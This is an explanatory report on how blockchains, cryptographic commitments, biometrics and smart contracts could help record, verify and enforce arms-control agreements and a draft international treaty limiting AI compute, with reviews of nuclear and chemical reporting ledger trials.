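# Blockchain, biometrics and smart contracts as enforcement tools for international AI and arms-control agreements

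## What it takes to enforce an agreement between states

States have signed many agreements that limit weapons, and some researchers and officials now want similar agreements for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No world government or police force can make states comply with them. A small literature proposes that technology could help enforce them. The proposals use blockchains (records copied across many computers so that nobody can alter them in secret), biometrics (identifying people by face, iris or fingerprint) and smart contracts (programs that carry out agreed steps, such as a payment, when set conditions are met).

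The United Nations Security Council comes closest to an authority above states. The security analyst Brad Roberts describes it as the court of last resort for the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*). But each of its five permanent members has nuclear weapons and can veto action. A state can also leave a treaty, as North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before it tested a bomb. So an agreement between states lasts only while each party prefers keeping it to breaking it.

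### Recording, verification and enforcement

Holding a state to an agreement involves three separate tasks. Recording means keeping an account of what each party declared and did, in a form that nobody can change undetected. Verification means finding out whether a party is complying. Enforcement means making a party that breaks the agreement suffer a penalty or lose an ability. If a state declares 500 warheads, a perfect record proves only that it declared 500. Someone still has to count the warheads and, if there are 700, act on the discrepancy.

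Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the debate of his day did not go beyond verification. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) examined the likelihood that the risk of detection alone will not deter a violator, who must also fear consequences that outweigh the gain. In January 1961, he asked in *Foreign Affairs* what should follow detection. He wrote that a government planning to cheat has little to fear "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

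Roberts recounts how Iklé assessed the possible reactions to a violation. Iklé considered world opinion a weak response because memories are short. He expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and he doubted that the injured state would keep them up once they interfered with its other policies. Military measures could be restorative, putting the injured side back where it would have stood without the treaty, or punitive, going beyond that. A cheat who faces only restoration can reason that cheating may bring an advantage and will at worst leave the two sides even.

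Simple arithmetic shows why responding to violations can matter more than detecting them. Let G be the gain from cheating unpunished, p the chance that others detect it, and q the chance that they respond once they have. If the response only cancels the gain, the violator's expected gain is (1 − pq)G, which is never below zero, so the violator loses nothing by trying. If the response also inflicts a loss L, the expected gain becomes (1 − pq)G − pqL, which is negative only when L is larger than G(1 − pq)/(pq). Suppose inspectors catch nine violations in ten but the other parties act on only one in five of those. The loss then has to exceed about four and a half times the gain. Perfect inspection would lower that multiple only to four. If inspectors still catch nine in ten but the response rate rises to nine in ten, a loss of about a quarter of the gain is enough. These numbers are invented,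 but whenever q is much lower than p, raising q reduces the required loss more than raising p by the same amount.

Roberts's history suggests that q is often low. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq, because neither group felt threatened by the violator in the other region. States may also doubt the evidence. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia (the "Yellow Rain" allegations), but failed to convince many of its own friends. Roberts adds that governments may find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it. Better records would remove that excuse but would not make governments more willing to act. This explains the interest in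 penalties that need no new political decision, such as deposits that a violator would forfeit automatically.

In *The trust machine*, Lyndon Burford (2020), a researcher at King's College London, considers it extremely difficult, if not impossible, for any authority to enforce nuclear disarmament, and concludes that success depends more on trust in the verification process than on enforcing the outcome. Iklé would have objected that a violator may be willing to accept being caught. Which view holds depends on why states signed. Good verification alone may keep a state in the agreement if it wants the limit and worries only that others are cheating. It will not be enough for a state that signed intending to cheat, and Roberts counts several of these. Nobody can be sure beforehand which kind of state they are dealing with.

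### What an AI agreement might restrict

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a proposed treaty to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It appeared online as a companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The drafters say they are not experts in international law and call their numerical limits guesses. Most of the limits apply to AI compute, which is the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models and the calculations done on those chips.

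The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to be reported in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which could refuse or pause them. Smaller runs would be free of oversight.

A matching rule would require any linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared and monitored site. Each state would hand over a register of these clusters within 120 days, listing locations, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until the agency certified its destruction.

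The training limits help explain the threshold of 16. At the peak speed the draft assigns to an H100, 990 trillion operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years of uninterrupted work to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. However, they would reach the 10²³ limit on further training in about ten weeks and the reporting threshold in about one week. Real training runs below peak speed, so these are minimum times, but an undeclared cluster of just under 16 chips could still be used to break the treaty.

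The agreement would also limit research, including work on better training methods, training across scattered or consumer hardware, and more efficient AI chips. Enforcing these limits means watching people. Under *Article IX*, each state would penalise its own researchers for forbidden work, and the agency could interview people who used to work in the field and monitor their employment and whereabouts. That requires knowing who someone is, and biometrics might help.

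A state accused by another has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A majority of the agency's 15-member council can then order an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These range from cyber sabotage to, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. States would have to carry them out, so the draft's answer to Iklé's question depends on the same reluctant governments. The draft also lets a single state act on "credible evidence" of a dangerous project. Whether other governments saw such a strike as law enforcement or aggression would depend heavily on whether they believed the evidence.

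### The declarations of autumn 2026

Nothing that governments and companies signed in the autumn of 2026 comes close to meeting these requirements. On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI joined President Trump at the White House to sign a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (NPR, 2026) describes four voluntary steps, including internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) found no announced means of enforcing them, and *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the one-page text sets no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump said the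 agreement would hold because the companies had a lot to lose and would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The agreement is between one government and six American companies, so it places no obligation, even a moral one, on any other state.

On 9 November, six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an international declaration that France hosted. The developers among them promised to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to build mechanisms for shutting down their own models. Each company would control its own shutdown mechanism. The declaration mentions incentives but contains no penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the declaration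 lacks enforcement power, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Voluntary declarations can still be useful. According to the White House text, its steps might one day become law, and a later agreement could build on audits. For now, though, a signatory that broke either promise would suffer only some damage to its reputation.

### The technical terms

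A hash is a short, fixed-length value calculated from data. The same data always give the same hash, the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data. The Paris Call shows why this is useful. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), one sentence names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the same sentence also names verification. A reader could easily miss one word. Comparing hashes would show at once that the texts differ, but not which wording the signatories had agreed to. A stray space would also change the hash, so the parties would first have to agree on the exact file.

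Hashing alone does not protect short secrets well. If a state published the hash of its warhead count, a rival could hash every number up to 10,000 and look for the match. A commitment solves this by hashing the secret together with a long random value. The state can later reveal both and prove that the number never changed.

A private key is a secret number that a participant uses to sign messages. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that a signature was made with the private key and that the message has not changed since. The check cannot show who used the private key, so anyone who obtains it can act as that participant. A threshold signature reduces this risk because it is valid only if a set number of key holders sign, such as two out of three.

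A shared ledger, or blockchain, combines these parts. Participants sign entries, which the software groups into blocks. As Burford explains, each block's hash covers its entries, a timestamp and the previous block's hash. Altering an old entry therefore changes every later hash, and the altered copy no longer matches those on other participants' computers. The owners of those computers must agree on each addition under rules fixed in the software. Anyone with an internet connection can take part in a public ledger such as Bitcoin's. A permissioned ledger admits only named participants, and Burford expects that nuclear uses would almost certainly be of this type.

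A smart contract is a program on a ledger that carries out agreed steps when set conditions are met. In Burford's proposal, such programs would link remote sensors and alert the parties to a possible violation, which would help with verification. To enforce an agreement, the program would have to control something the violator values, such as money or the permission that a specially built chip might need to run.

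A smart contract cannot observe events outside its ledger, so it depends on an oracle, which is a person, sensor or service that reports them. Chips can supply some of these reports through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its own identity or the software it runs.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A state could publish cryptographic commitments to the number of chips at each of its sites, then prove that the hidden numbers add up to less than 100,000 without disclosing any of them. The proof covers only the committed numbers, so inspectors would still have to check that they match the chips in the buildings.

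A biometric match compares a new capture of a face, iris or fingerprint with a biometric template, the numerical description stored when the person enrolled. The two are never identical, so software calculates a similarity score and accepts anything above a chosen cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces false matches, in which the software accepts the wrong person, but increases false non-matches, in which it rejects the right one.

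### One inspection, from the door to the penalty

Suppose State A has promised to keep a data centre switched off, which the draft treaty requires wherever inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. State A has also placed a deposit under the control of a smart contract. An inspector arrives, and a camera at the door compares her iris with the template the treaty agency stored when it appointed her. The match unlocks the private key on her identity card.

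In a hypothetical case, an inspector checks a data center in State A that is supposed to be idle. Its electricity meter should show a few kilowatts for lighting and alarms, but it shows nine megawatts. She signs the reading with its time and place and sends it to a permissioned ledger, where every member state's computer stores a copy. State A can no longer deny that she reported it. The smart contract relies on her as its oracle, or source of outside data. It compares the reading with the agreed limit and transfers State A's deposit to the other parties without a government vote. The transfer does not stop State A's chips, which are still running.

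The outcome also depends on the meter. If State A had run a second cable around the meter, the same inspector would have signed a reading of a few kilowatts in good faith, every copy of the ledger would have stored that reading, and the deposit would not have moved.

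## How a shared ledger would hold treaty records

Suppose ten states have signed a treaty limiting nuclear warheads, and State A must declare how many it has. It will commit to a figure of 500 today but wants to keep it secret for some years.

### From declaration to block

An official fills in the form the treaty prescribes and adds a long random number. State A signs the file with its private key, so it cannot later disown the declaration, and encrypts the file for storage. It then publishes only the hash of the signed declaration and its random number, in a short, separately signed entry. Burford describes a different order, in which the state encrypts the file first, then signs the result and hashes the two together. That order can also work, but it needs care, because with some common ciphers a sender can prepare one encrypted file that decrypts to two different texts under two different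 keys. Hashing the readable text prevents this.

State A can keep the encrypted file in its own storage. A copy on the ledger would protect it against loss, but nine other governments would then hold the file and may be able to break its encryption in twenty years.

The other states' computers now have to agree to add the entry. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a standard method ("Byzantine" refers to a participant that may do anything, including lie). One member's computer acts as leader, gives the entry the next number in the sequence and sends it to the rest. Each computer checks the signature and confirms that it has not already accepted a different entry under that number, then sends all the others a message that it is ready. Once a computer has received matching messages from enough members, it sends a second message that it will commit, and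 once it has received enough of those, it records the entry. The second round of messages preserves the decision if the members have to replace a leader that crashes or stalls.

The computers that keep a shared ledger can agree only on what a state declared, and they cannot check the declaration against its actual warheads. In *Blockchain Technology*, Miotto (2022) proposes a permissioned ledger of ammunition stocks for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and writes that the agreement procedure would make countries test the truthfulness of new data. It would not, for the same reason.

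The software then places the entry in a block together with the hash of the previous block. Suppose State A's entry is in block 40, the ledger has reached block 90, and State A now wants to change its declared figure to 450. If it changes its own copy of block 40, that block's hash no longer matches the one stored in block 41. State A can repair this by recalculating blocks 41 to 90, which takes only a moment because a permissioned ledger does not use the deliberately slow calculations that protect Bitcoin. Its copy is then consistent again, but its last hash differs from the last hash on the nine other computers, so comparing the last hashes reveals a change anywhere in the history. If the members sign each block they approve, the others can also show whose copy is genuine, because the altered block 40 carries only State A's signature.

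The members also have to choose a hash function, and each may suspect that a rival's function has hidden weaknesses. For the United States and Russia, Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, apply both an American function and a Russian one and join the results. A forger would have to defeat both functions, but a flaw in either one might reveal the data. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, point to more complex combinations that keep every needed property as long as one of the functions has it.

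### How many states must agree

The members of a ledger can reach consensus even if some of them lie, crash or fall silent. If messages may arrive late, a network of n members can tolerate f such members only if n ≥ 3f + 1. Castro and Liskov derive this rule as follows. Up to f members may never reply, so the group must be able to decide after n − f answers. But the silent members may be honest ones with a bad connection, in which case as many as f of the answers received may come from liars. The other n − 2f answers, which are honest, must outnumber those f, so n must be larger than 3f.

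With ten states (n), the ledger can tolerate up to three that lie (f). *AWARE* (2020), a paper on ledgers spread over long distances, gives the number of approvals an entry needs in systems of this type as (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up, which here is seven. Any two groups of seven drawn from ten states have at least four states in common. If no more than three states are lying, at least one of those four is honest, and an honest state will not approve two different entries for the same place in the sequence. The ledger therefore cannot hold one version of a declaration for some members and another for the rest.

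The drawback is that any four of the ten states can halt the ledger by refusing to approve new entries, because the remaining six are too few to approve one. The old entries stay readable, but nobody can add to them. Admitting an eleventh or twelfth state would not raise the number of liars the group can tolerate, but admitting a thirteenth would.

The treaty's drafters could choose a threshold other than seven. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, set out the conditions for any threshold q: conflicting records become possible once there are 2q − n liars, and additions stop once fewer than q members cooperate. For ten states that gives:

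| Approvals required | States that can halt the ledger | Liars who could create conflicting records |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 9 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

The right row for a treaty depends on what its members are tempted to do. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) considers participants who are willing to falsify a record but don't want to stop the system. A treaty among such states could require eight or nine approvals. But a state that expects to be accused gains if the ledger stops before anyone can enter the inspectors' report. If nine approvals were required, it could stop the ledger with the help of only one other state.

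A treaty could also set a long deadline for messages, such as a week, because its records are seldom urgent. If members can rely on every message arriving by the deadline, an honest majority is enough, as *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) explains, so ten states could tolerate four liars instead of three. But Castro and Liskov warn against depending on such limits, because an attacker who delays an honest member's messages for long enough can make the others treat that member as faulty. An attacker could do this by cutting off an embassy's connection, which is easier than taking over its computer.

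The calculations above assume that each state decides independently whether to lie. Castro and Liskov also assume that members fail independently, and advise giving each computer different software, a different password and a different administrator. Those precautions help against hackers but don't stop allied states from acting together. Suppose each of the ten states has a 5% chance of misbehaving in a given year (an invented figure). If they decide independently, the chance that four or more misbehave in the same year is about one in a thousand. If four of them are allies who always act together, it is at least one in twenty. Frank and colleagues add that a member's trustworthiness can change with the geopolitical situation, so a threshold that was safe when the treaty was signed may not stay safe.

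A bloc of four can halt the ledger, and if one of its members is the leader, it can also get two conflicting versions of an entry approved. The leader sends one version to three of the other six states and the second version to the remaining three. All four allies approve both, so each version gets its seven approvals. The two groups can discover the fraud by comparing copies, and the double signatures prove who committed it, but by then a government may have acted on the false version. A bloc of seven can add or keep out any entry without this deception.

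Some ledger software lets members specify who must approve each kind of entry. Persi Paoli and Vestergaard (2021), in *Exploring Distributed Ledger Technology for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation*, mention the "endorsement policies" of Hyperledger Fabric, a widely used permissioned ledger. A treaty could use such a policy to require approval from each of two rival alliances. Neither alliance could then add an entry alone, and each would have a veto, as the Security Council's permanent members do today. The policy should also count governments rather than computers. Burford expects each country to run one or more computers, and a government that ran five would otherwise have five votes.

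Withdrawals cause a related problem. If three of the ten states leave, an entry still needs seven approvals, so any one of the remaining seven can block every entry, including the one that would remove the departed members. Once that entry passes, the seven-member group tolerates two liars and needs five approvals. If a fourth state leaves before that entry passes, the ledger stops for good unless the treaty provides a way to restart it outside the software.

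### Keeping the figure secret

State A's random number has to be long. Without a random number, a rival could use an ordinary laptop to hash every count from 0 to 10,000 in well under a second. A random number of 16 binary digits would raise the work to about 655 million attempts, which a government could still do easily. With 256 binary digits, there would be about 10⁸¹ combinations, too many for any computer to search.

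Encrypted counts also need randomness. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, so a rival who holds the encrypted count could encrypt all 10,001 possible values and compare the results, unless the encryption adds randomness, as modern schemes do. State A also needs a new random number for every entry. If it used the same one each year, equal counts would give equal hashes and show that its arsenal had not changed. Once it opened one declaration, the rival would also know the random number and could use it to guess the counts in all the others.

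### Opening a declaration in stages

A state may accept that it must eventually disclose everything but refuse to do so at the start. North Korea is the hard case because, as Philippe and colleagues observe, the United States wanted a full list of nuclear sites early in any deal, and that list would also serve as a list of targets if the talks collapsed. Burford, who borrows their term "cryptographic escrow", suggests that states record cryptographic commitments to complete declarations on a ledger at the start and reveal the contents as diplomacy advances.

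The idea is older than blockchains. *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of a 2005 study by the US National Academies, compares it to a sealed bid that nobody can open without the bidder's cooperation. Its main advantage is that a state must decide whether to lie before it knows which records the others will ask to see, and must then keep every later record consistent with any lie. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, add that old commitments would let a state prove the history of a particular weapon years later, when inspectors can no longer reconstruct it.

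Philippe and colleagues use a hash tree so that a state can reveal one site without revealing the rest. They lay a grid over North Korea with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart, which gives 151,200 points. For each point, the state makes a commitment stating what is there, or that nothing is. The software hashes these commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single value remains. That value is short enough to write on a slip of paper, and it commits the state to the entire map. To reveal one point, the state discloses its contents and 18 other hashes, from which anyone can recalculate the final value without learning what is at the other points.

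The empty points hide the number of sites, which the paper estimates at 100 to 200, and let the state prove that it did not declare a given place. If the United States suspects a certain valley, it can send the coordinates, and North Korea must show whether its declaration includes a site there. If it does, inspectors can wait until that site's turn comes, but if it does not, North Korea has to allow a special inspection.

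Each site's record also has layers. The first holds the facility's type, coordinates and status, along with a random number from the inspectors. Including this number proves that the state made the commitment after receiving it. A second layer gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the quantities of uranium and plutonium, and the state could leave this layer sealed until just before a visit.

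Random sampling lets inspectors become confident in a state's records after seeing only a small share of them. In an example from the National Academies, a state has 500 missiles and has put extra warheads on 100 of them. Inspectors who check ten missiles at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one of those 100, and about a 99% chance if they check twenty. North Korea would probably prefer to choose the order of disclosure and begin with sites that the Americans already know. That would make the checks much weaker evidence, because a cheating state would leave its false records until last.

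A state can also stop opening its records. The hashes would then prove that it had committed to records it now refuses to show, but nobody could use them to read the contents. The same would be true of a register of AI chips, which could be held in escrow like a warhead list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report, includes cryptographic escrow among its concepts.

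### What the entries give away

A sealed entry still shows who wrote it and when. Burford cites Australian researchers who built a trial ledger for nuclear material and warned that other members might learn something from the pattern of transactions. If State A must make an entry whenever it moves a warhead, its rivals can infer from forty entries in one night that something is happening. If satellite images show a single convoy leaving a depot a few minutes after an entry appears, the rivals can guess which entry records the convoy's movement.

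The National Academies note that a list with one sealed record per weapon still reveals how many weapons there are, and suggest adding dummy records to hide the number. Perry and Zhukov's system hides it by concealing which records belong to the same warhead. Each event in a warhead's life produces a commitment, with a zero-knowledge proof that the event obeys the treaty's rules. The link to the warhead's previous record stays sealed, so the other side cannot tell whether a hundred entries concern a hundred warheads or one. Opening a record can still reveal more than its contents. If the United States reveals that an entry describes maintenance at its Pantex plant in Texas, and reveals the link to the previous entry, Russia learns that the warhead was already at Pantex at the time of that previous entry, because the rules do not allow it to move without a transport record.

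State A could disguise its activity by sending the same number of entries every day, using dummy entries to make up the number. Perry and Zhukov calculate that 10,000 updates a day for thirty years would take up only about 22 gigabytes of storage. The computing demands would be greater, because each dummy would need a proof to be indistinguishable from a real entry. Their prototype needs about 37 minutes of server time per proof, so 10,000 entries a day would keep roughly 260 servers busy around the clock. Sending entries in a weekly batch takes less computing, but it delays the information that the treaty was meant to provide.

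Sharing copies of the ledger also creates a risk of leaks. Castro and Liskov's method protects the record against a dishonest member who alters it, but not against one who leaks it. If ten governments hold copies, a deliberate leak or careless handling by any one of them could expose everything readable on the ledger.

### Whether the ledger is needed

Hashing lets parties check that an opened declaration matches the original. Burford sees this as the special value of a blockchain escrow, but hashing does not require a blockchain. Philippe and colleagues imagine North Korean diplomats carrying the top hash value to the negotiating table on a piece of paper. In Perry and Zhukov's system, the two states send their commitments directly to each other, and each keeps what it receives. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a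 state that limits its missiles without a treaty partner. The state would publish protected declarations and show empty silos to satellites, using open-source software and public random numbers to select the silos.

With ten states, the simplest alternative is a signed database. A secretariat runs it, each state signs its own declarations, and every member receives a full copy each night. The secretariat cannot alter a declaration, because it cannot forge the state's signature. But it could lose a declaration, or record a complaint a day late to help a friendly state.

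A public append-only log makes that harder. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a set of logs that record the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Each log has a single operator, who arranges the entries in a hash tree like the one for North Korea and regularly signs the top value. The operator gives each submitter a signed promise to include the entry within a set time, so if the entry is missing after that, the submitter has evidence against the operator. Anyone can also ask for a short proof that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries. The operator could still show different trees to different people, who would find out only by comparing top values. Ten embassies could do this by exchanging one line of text a week.

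Speed is not a reason to use a ledger either. The draft AI treaty would have states update their chip registers at least every 90 days. A clerk could manage the resulting workload for ten states, which is about forty routine entries a year plus notices of moved chips.

Burford argues that a ledger would save money and simplify negotiations because no central authority would have to keep the data. Persi Paoli and Vestergaard are more cautious. Somebody must still admit members to a permissioned ledger and control their access, and they see these tasks as its main vulnerabilities. Many states already accept a central record-keeper. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons, receives around a million reports a year.

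A shared ledger is worth the added complexity when several states that distrust one another all need to write to the record, cannot accept any single operator, and must agree on one version before anyone acts on it. A log lets members detect a false version afterwards, whereas a ledger prevents one from forming if few enough participants are dishonest. That difference matters if a penalty follows automatically. Under the draft AI treaty, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint. If a smart contract took the state's deposit as soon as it missed that deadline, the members would need a single agreed answer to whether the acknowledgement had arrived in time, and discovering an operator's misconduct a week later would be too late. State A's sealed warhead count has no such deadline, so nine signed copies in nine foreign ministries would protect it just as well.

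## What trials of treaty ledgers have shown

Since 2017, researchers in the United States, Australia and Finland have studied or built ledgers for nuclear and chemical reporting. None of these systems has carried a treaty's official reports, but the trials show which reporting tasks software can already handle. Some of the builders acknowledge that an ordinary database could often handle the same tasks.

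### Matching nuclear shipments

When one nuclear plant ships uranium to another, reports of both the shipment and the receipt go to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency then has to pair the reports, a task called transit matching. If a shipment has no matching receipt, the cause may be a typing error, or material may have gone missing.

Pairing shipment and receipt reports for nuclear material is slow, as Frazar, Schanfein and colleagues (2017) explain in *Exploratory study on potential safeguards applications for shared ledger technology*. Most states have until 30 days after the end of the month to report a transfer, so a shipment on 1 March need not appear until 30 April. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs its matching software about every two weeks. The software can match about 95% of transfers within a country but only 25% of those between countries, and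 analysts match the rest by hand. In 2014, some 3,000 to 4,000 records remained unmatched each quarter.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, produced the study but built nothing at this stage. In its main example, every member state would hold an encrypted copy of every report. Other states could see who had reported and when, but only the IAEA could read the contents. A government could then check at once whether other states were reporting on time, instead of waiting for the agency's annual summary. Frazar and colleagues thought this openness was a ledger's only unique benefit. They wrote that modern databases might do as well or better at making reporting faster and cleaner. They also warned that a ledger would be of little or no use if states refused to share even encrypted data.

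Matching experts had already suggested several fixes to the existing system that don't require a ledger. States could report more often, use the same batch name for a shipment and its receipt, and add container numbers to their reports.

A second PNNL study compared seven possible uses and favoured transit matching. The laboratory then built a prototype, which Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues (2019) describe in *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype*. They used simulated reports, including cases in which the receiver splits one shipment into several batches or combines several into one. When a receipt arrives, the program searches for shipments with the same batch name, the same element and the right pair of sites. Each candidate starts with a score of 1 and loses points for differences in mass, number of items and date, with the tolerance for dates set at 60 days. The program marks high-scoring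 pairs as matched and lower-scoring pairs as partly matched, and shows which differences lowered the score. The IAEA can then add a clarification, or the state can add a correction, while the original entry stays on the ledger.

The score is probably the most useful part of the project. An inspector who knows that two records differ only by two kilograms of uranium knows what to ask about. But Frazar and colleagues acknowledge that existing workflow software could also provide the scores and the immediate matching. In their view, only the tamper-evident record of the agency's matching decisions requires a blockchain. Even that record doesn't seem to need one, since a signed public log, like those browsers rely on, would also expose later changes.

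The prototype never tested cooperation between parties that distrust each other, because the development tool did not let two users work on the same ledger from separate computers. It also failed on confidentiality, because every state's authority had to be able to read the other states' records to find matches. The team concedes that this would not be feasible under today's safeguards system. Letting only the IAEA read the records would solve the problem, but the agency would then do the matching itself, as it does now.

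No real operator took part, and nobody played the part of a cheating one. The team left out cases in which a plant renames or regroups batches in its own store, and it reported no match rate to compare with the IAEA's 95% and 25%. The rule about batch names may also exclude some of the hardest cases, since the system would never score two records that use different names for the same material. The team recommended rebuilding the system for several organisations and adding a usable interface.

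Other work at the US laboratories has not settled the matter. *Prototype Distributed Ledger Technology of UF6 Cylinder Tracking in Ethereum* (Pattengale and Farley, 2019), from Sandia National Laboratories, describes a ledger for tracking cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. A later study by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory examined whether ledgers could help prevent the misuse of technology. It concluded that they offered no significant advantage over established tools for documenting ownership and monitoring access to protected information.

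### The Australian and Finnish prototypes

A trial can easily overstate the benefits of a ledger. If a regulator replaces emailed forms with a blockchain and errors fall, the improvement may come from the new online form rather than the blockchain. Yu, Obbard and Le (2018), in *Evaluation of a blockchain based nuclear materials accounting platform in Australia*, tried to separate the two effects. Australia had just moved its national nuclear accounts, called NUMBAT, to a central database with an online portal. The researchers, at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), built a permissioned ledger that met the same user requirements and stored data in Code 10, the IAEA's standard reporting format. Safeguards professionals and other nuclear experts then tried both systems.

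Every treaty ledger needs this comparison, but the abstract for the IAEA's 2018 symposium describes it without giving a result. The UNSW ledger later took the name SLUMBAT, for "shared ledger NUMBAT". Yu, Putra and colleagues (2021), in *The SLUMBAT Demo of Blockchain Based Nuclear Safeguards*, tested it on a fuel-supply scenario with two states and their national and international regulators. They report that it allowed detailed control over who could see what, removed duplicate reporting and made transit matching simpler. A central database shared by both states could also remove duplicate reporting. The descriptions of the trials don't mention any participant trying to falsify or block a record.

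SLUMBAT led to SLAFKA, a prototype modelled on Finland's national accounts. The Finnish Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority developed it with UNSW and the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, and the partners launched it in Helsinki on 10 March 2020. The participants on the ledger were fictional. The Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Tutorial* lists three operators and three regulators, with names such as FinREG and WorldREG.

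Finland had practical reasons to be interested. In a September 2019 survey, Finnish operators complained of mistakes in reporting and software errors. They sent reports to their own regulator over secure lines but to the European Commission by unencrypted email. The Finnish regulator, the Commission and the IAEA kept separate accounts and did not compare balances, so an error could go unnoticed for a long time. Encrypted email and an agreement to compare balances would fix two of these problems.

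The case for a ledger is stronger at Finland's underground store for spent nuclear fuel, which will operate for about 100 years. Inspectors cannot examine the fuel once it is buried more than 400 metres down, so they will depend heavily on records made beforehand. A ledger shared with outside regulators would make it hard for a future Finnish government to rewrite those records, although it could not show that the fuel was still there.

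Persi Paoli and Vestergaard explain that in SLAFKA, operators record transfers directly with each other while the regulators watch. This creates one shared record instead of separate reports that someone has to pair, which saves work but may also remove a check. When a sender and a receiver measure a shipment independently, a disagreement can expose a theft. If the receiver just accepts the sender's figure, the ledger will show a match whether or not all the material arrived. A working system should make the receiver enter its own measurement before it sees the sender's.

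SLAFKA's builders presented it as a demonstration of data management and access rules, and they do not list testing it against a dishonest operator among its purposes. It has not become Finland's accounting system. UNSW's Edward Obbard has since contributed to an exploratory IAEA task on ledgers, according to UNSW's *Supporting ASNO and IAEA in new technologies for nuclear safeguards*. The university also plans to add homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, so regulators could track material without learning the quantities. That would address the confidentiality problem PNNL encountered.

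In 2020 and 2021, Sellafield Ltd, which runs the Sellafield nuclear site in England, worked with two technology organisations on a proof of concept for nuclear waste records. *Blockchain-powered Nuclear Waste Data Management*, by Vestergaard and Geater, describes the project. It dealt with industrial record-keeping rather than treaty compliance.

### MATCH and the chemical trade

The most extensive trial concerns the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members must declare each year how much they import and export of certain chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then compares the importer's and exporter's declarations. *MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75% of the declared transfers above the reporting threshold showed a discrepancy in the 2023 figures, up from 66% in 2017. Resolving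 a discrepancy can take from several months to more than a year, and sometimes the other government never replies.

Most of the causes they describe are mundane. Clerks misplace decimal points or mistype the number that identifies a chemical. Companies inside a customs union may not realise that a delivery to another member country counts as an international transfer. Some record the country that paid instead of the one that received the goods. Several governments said a top cause was companies failing to recognise or report a controlled chemical in a mixture, such as a flame retardant for plastics.

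The Stimson Center built MATCH (Monitoring and Tracking Chemicals) with Canadian government funding. The exporter and importer enter a shipment on the same system, which converts units, flags differences and lets either company add a correction. The system then adds up the year's trade for each government's declaration. Its two versions both used invented countries and companies. MATCH 1.0 (2021 to 2023) had five states, six companies and four chemicals. MATCH 2.0 expanded to 49 chemicals and added a customs authority and a state outside the convention.

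Officials from 12 national authorities joined the OPCW, two industry organisations and a civil society group in testing MATCH 2.0. They spent 362 hours on it, or about 23 hours per organisation. Unlike the PNNL prototype, MATCH was tried by people who would have to use such a system. But because the trade was fictional, the trial could not measure how far MATCH would reduce the 75% discrepancy rate.

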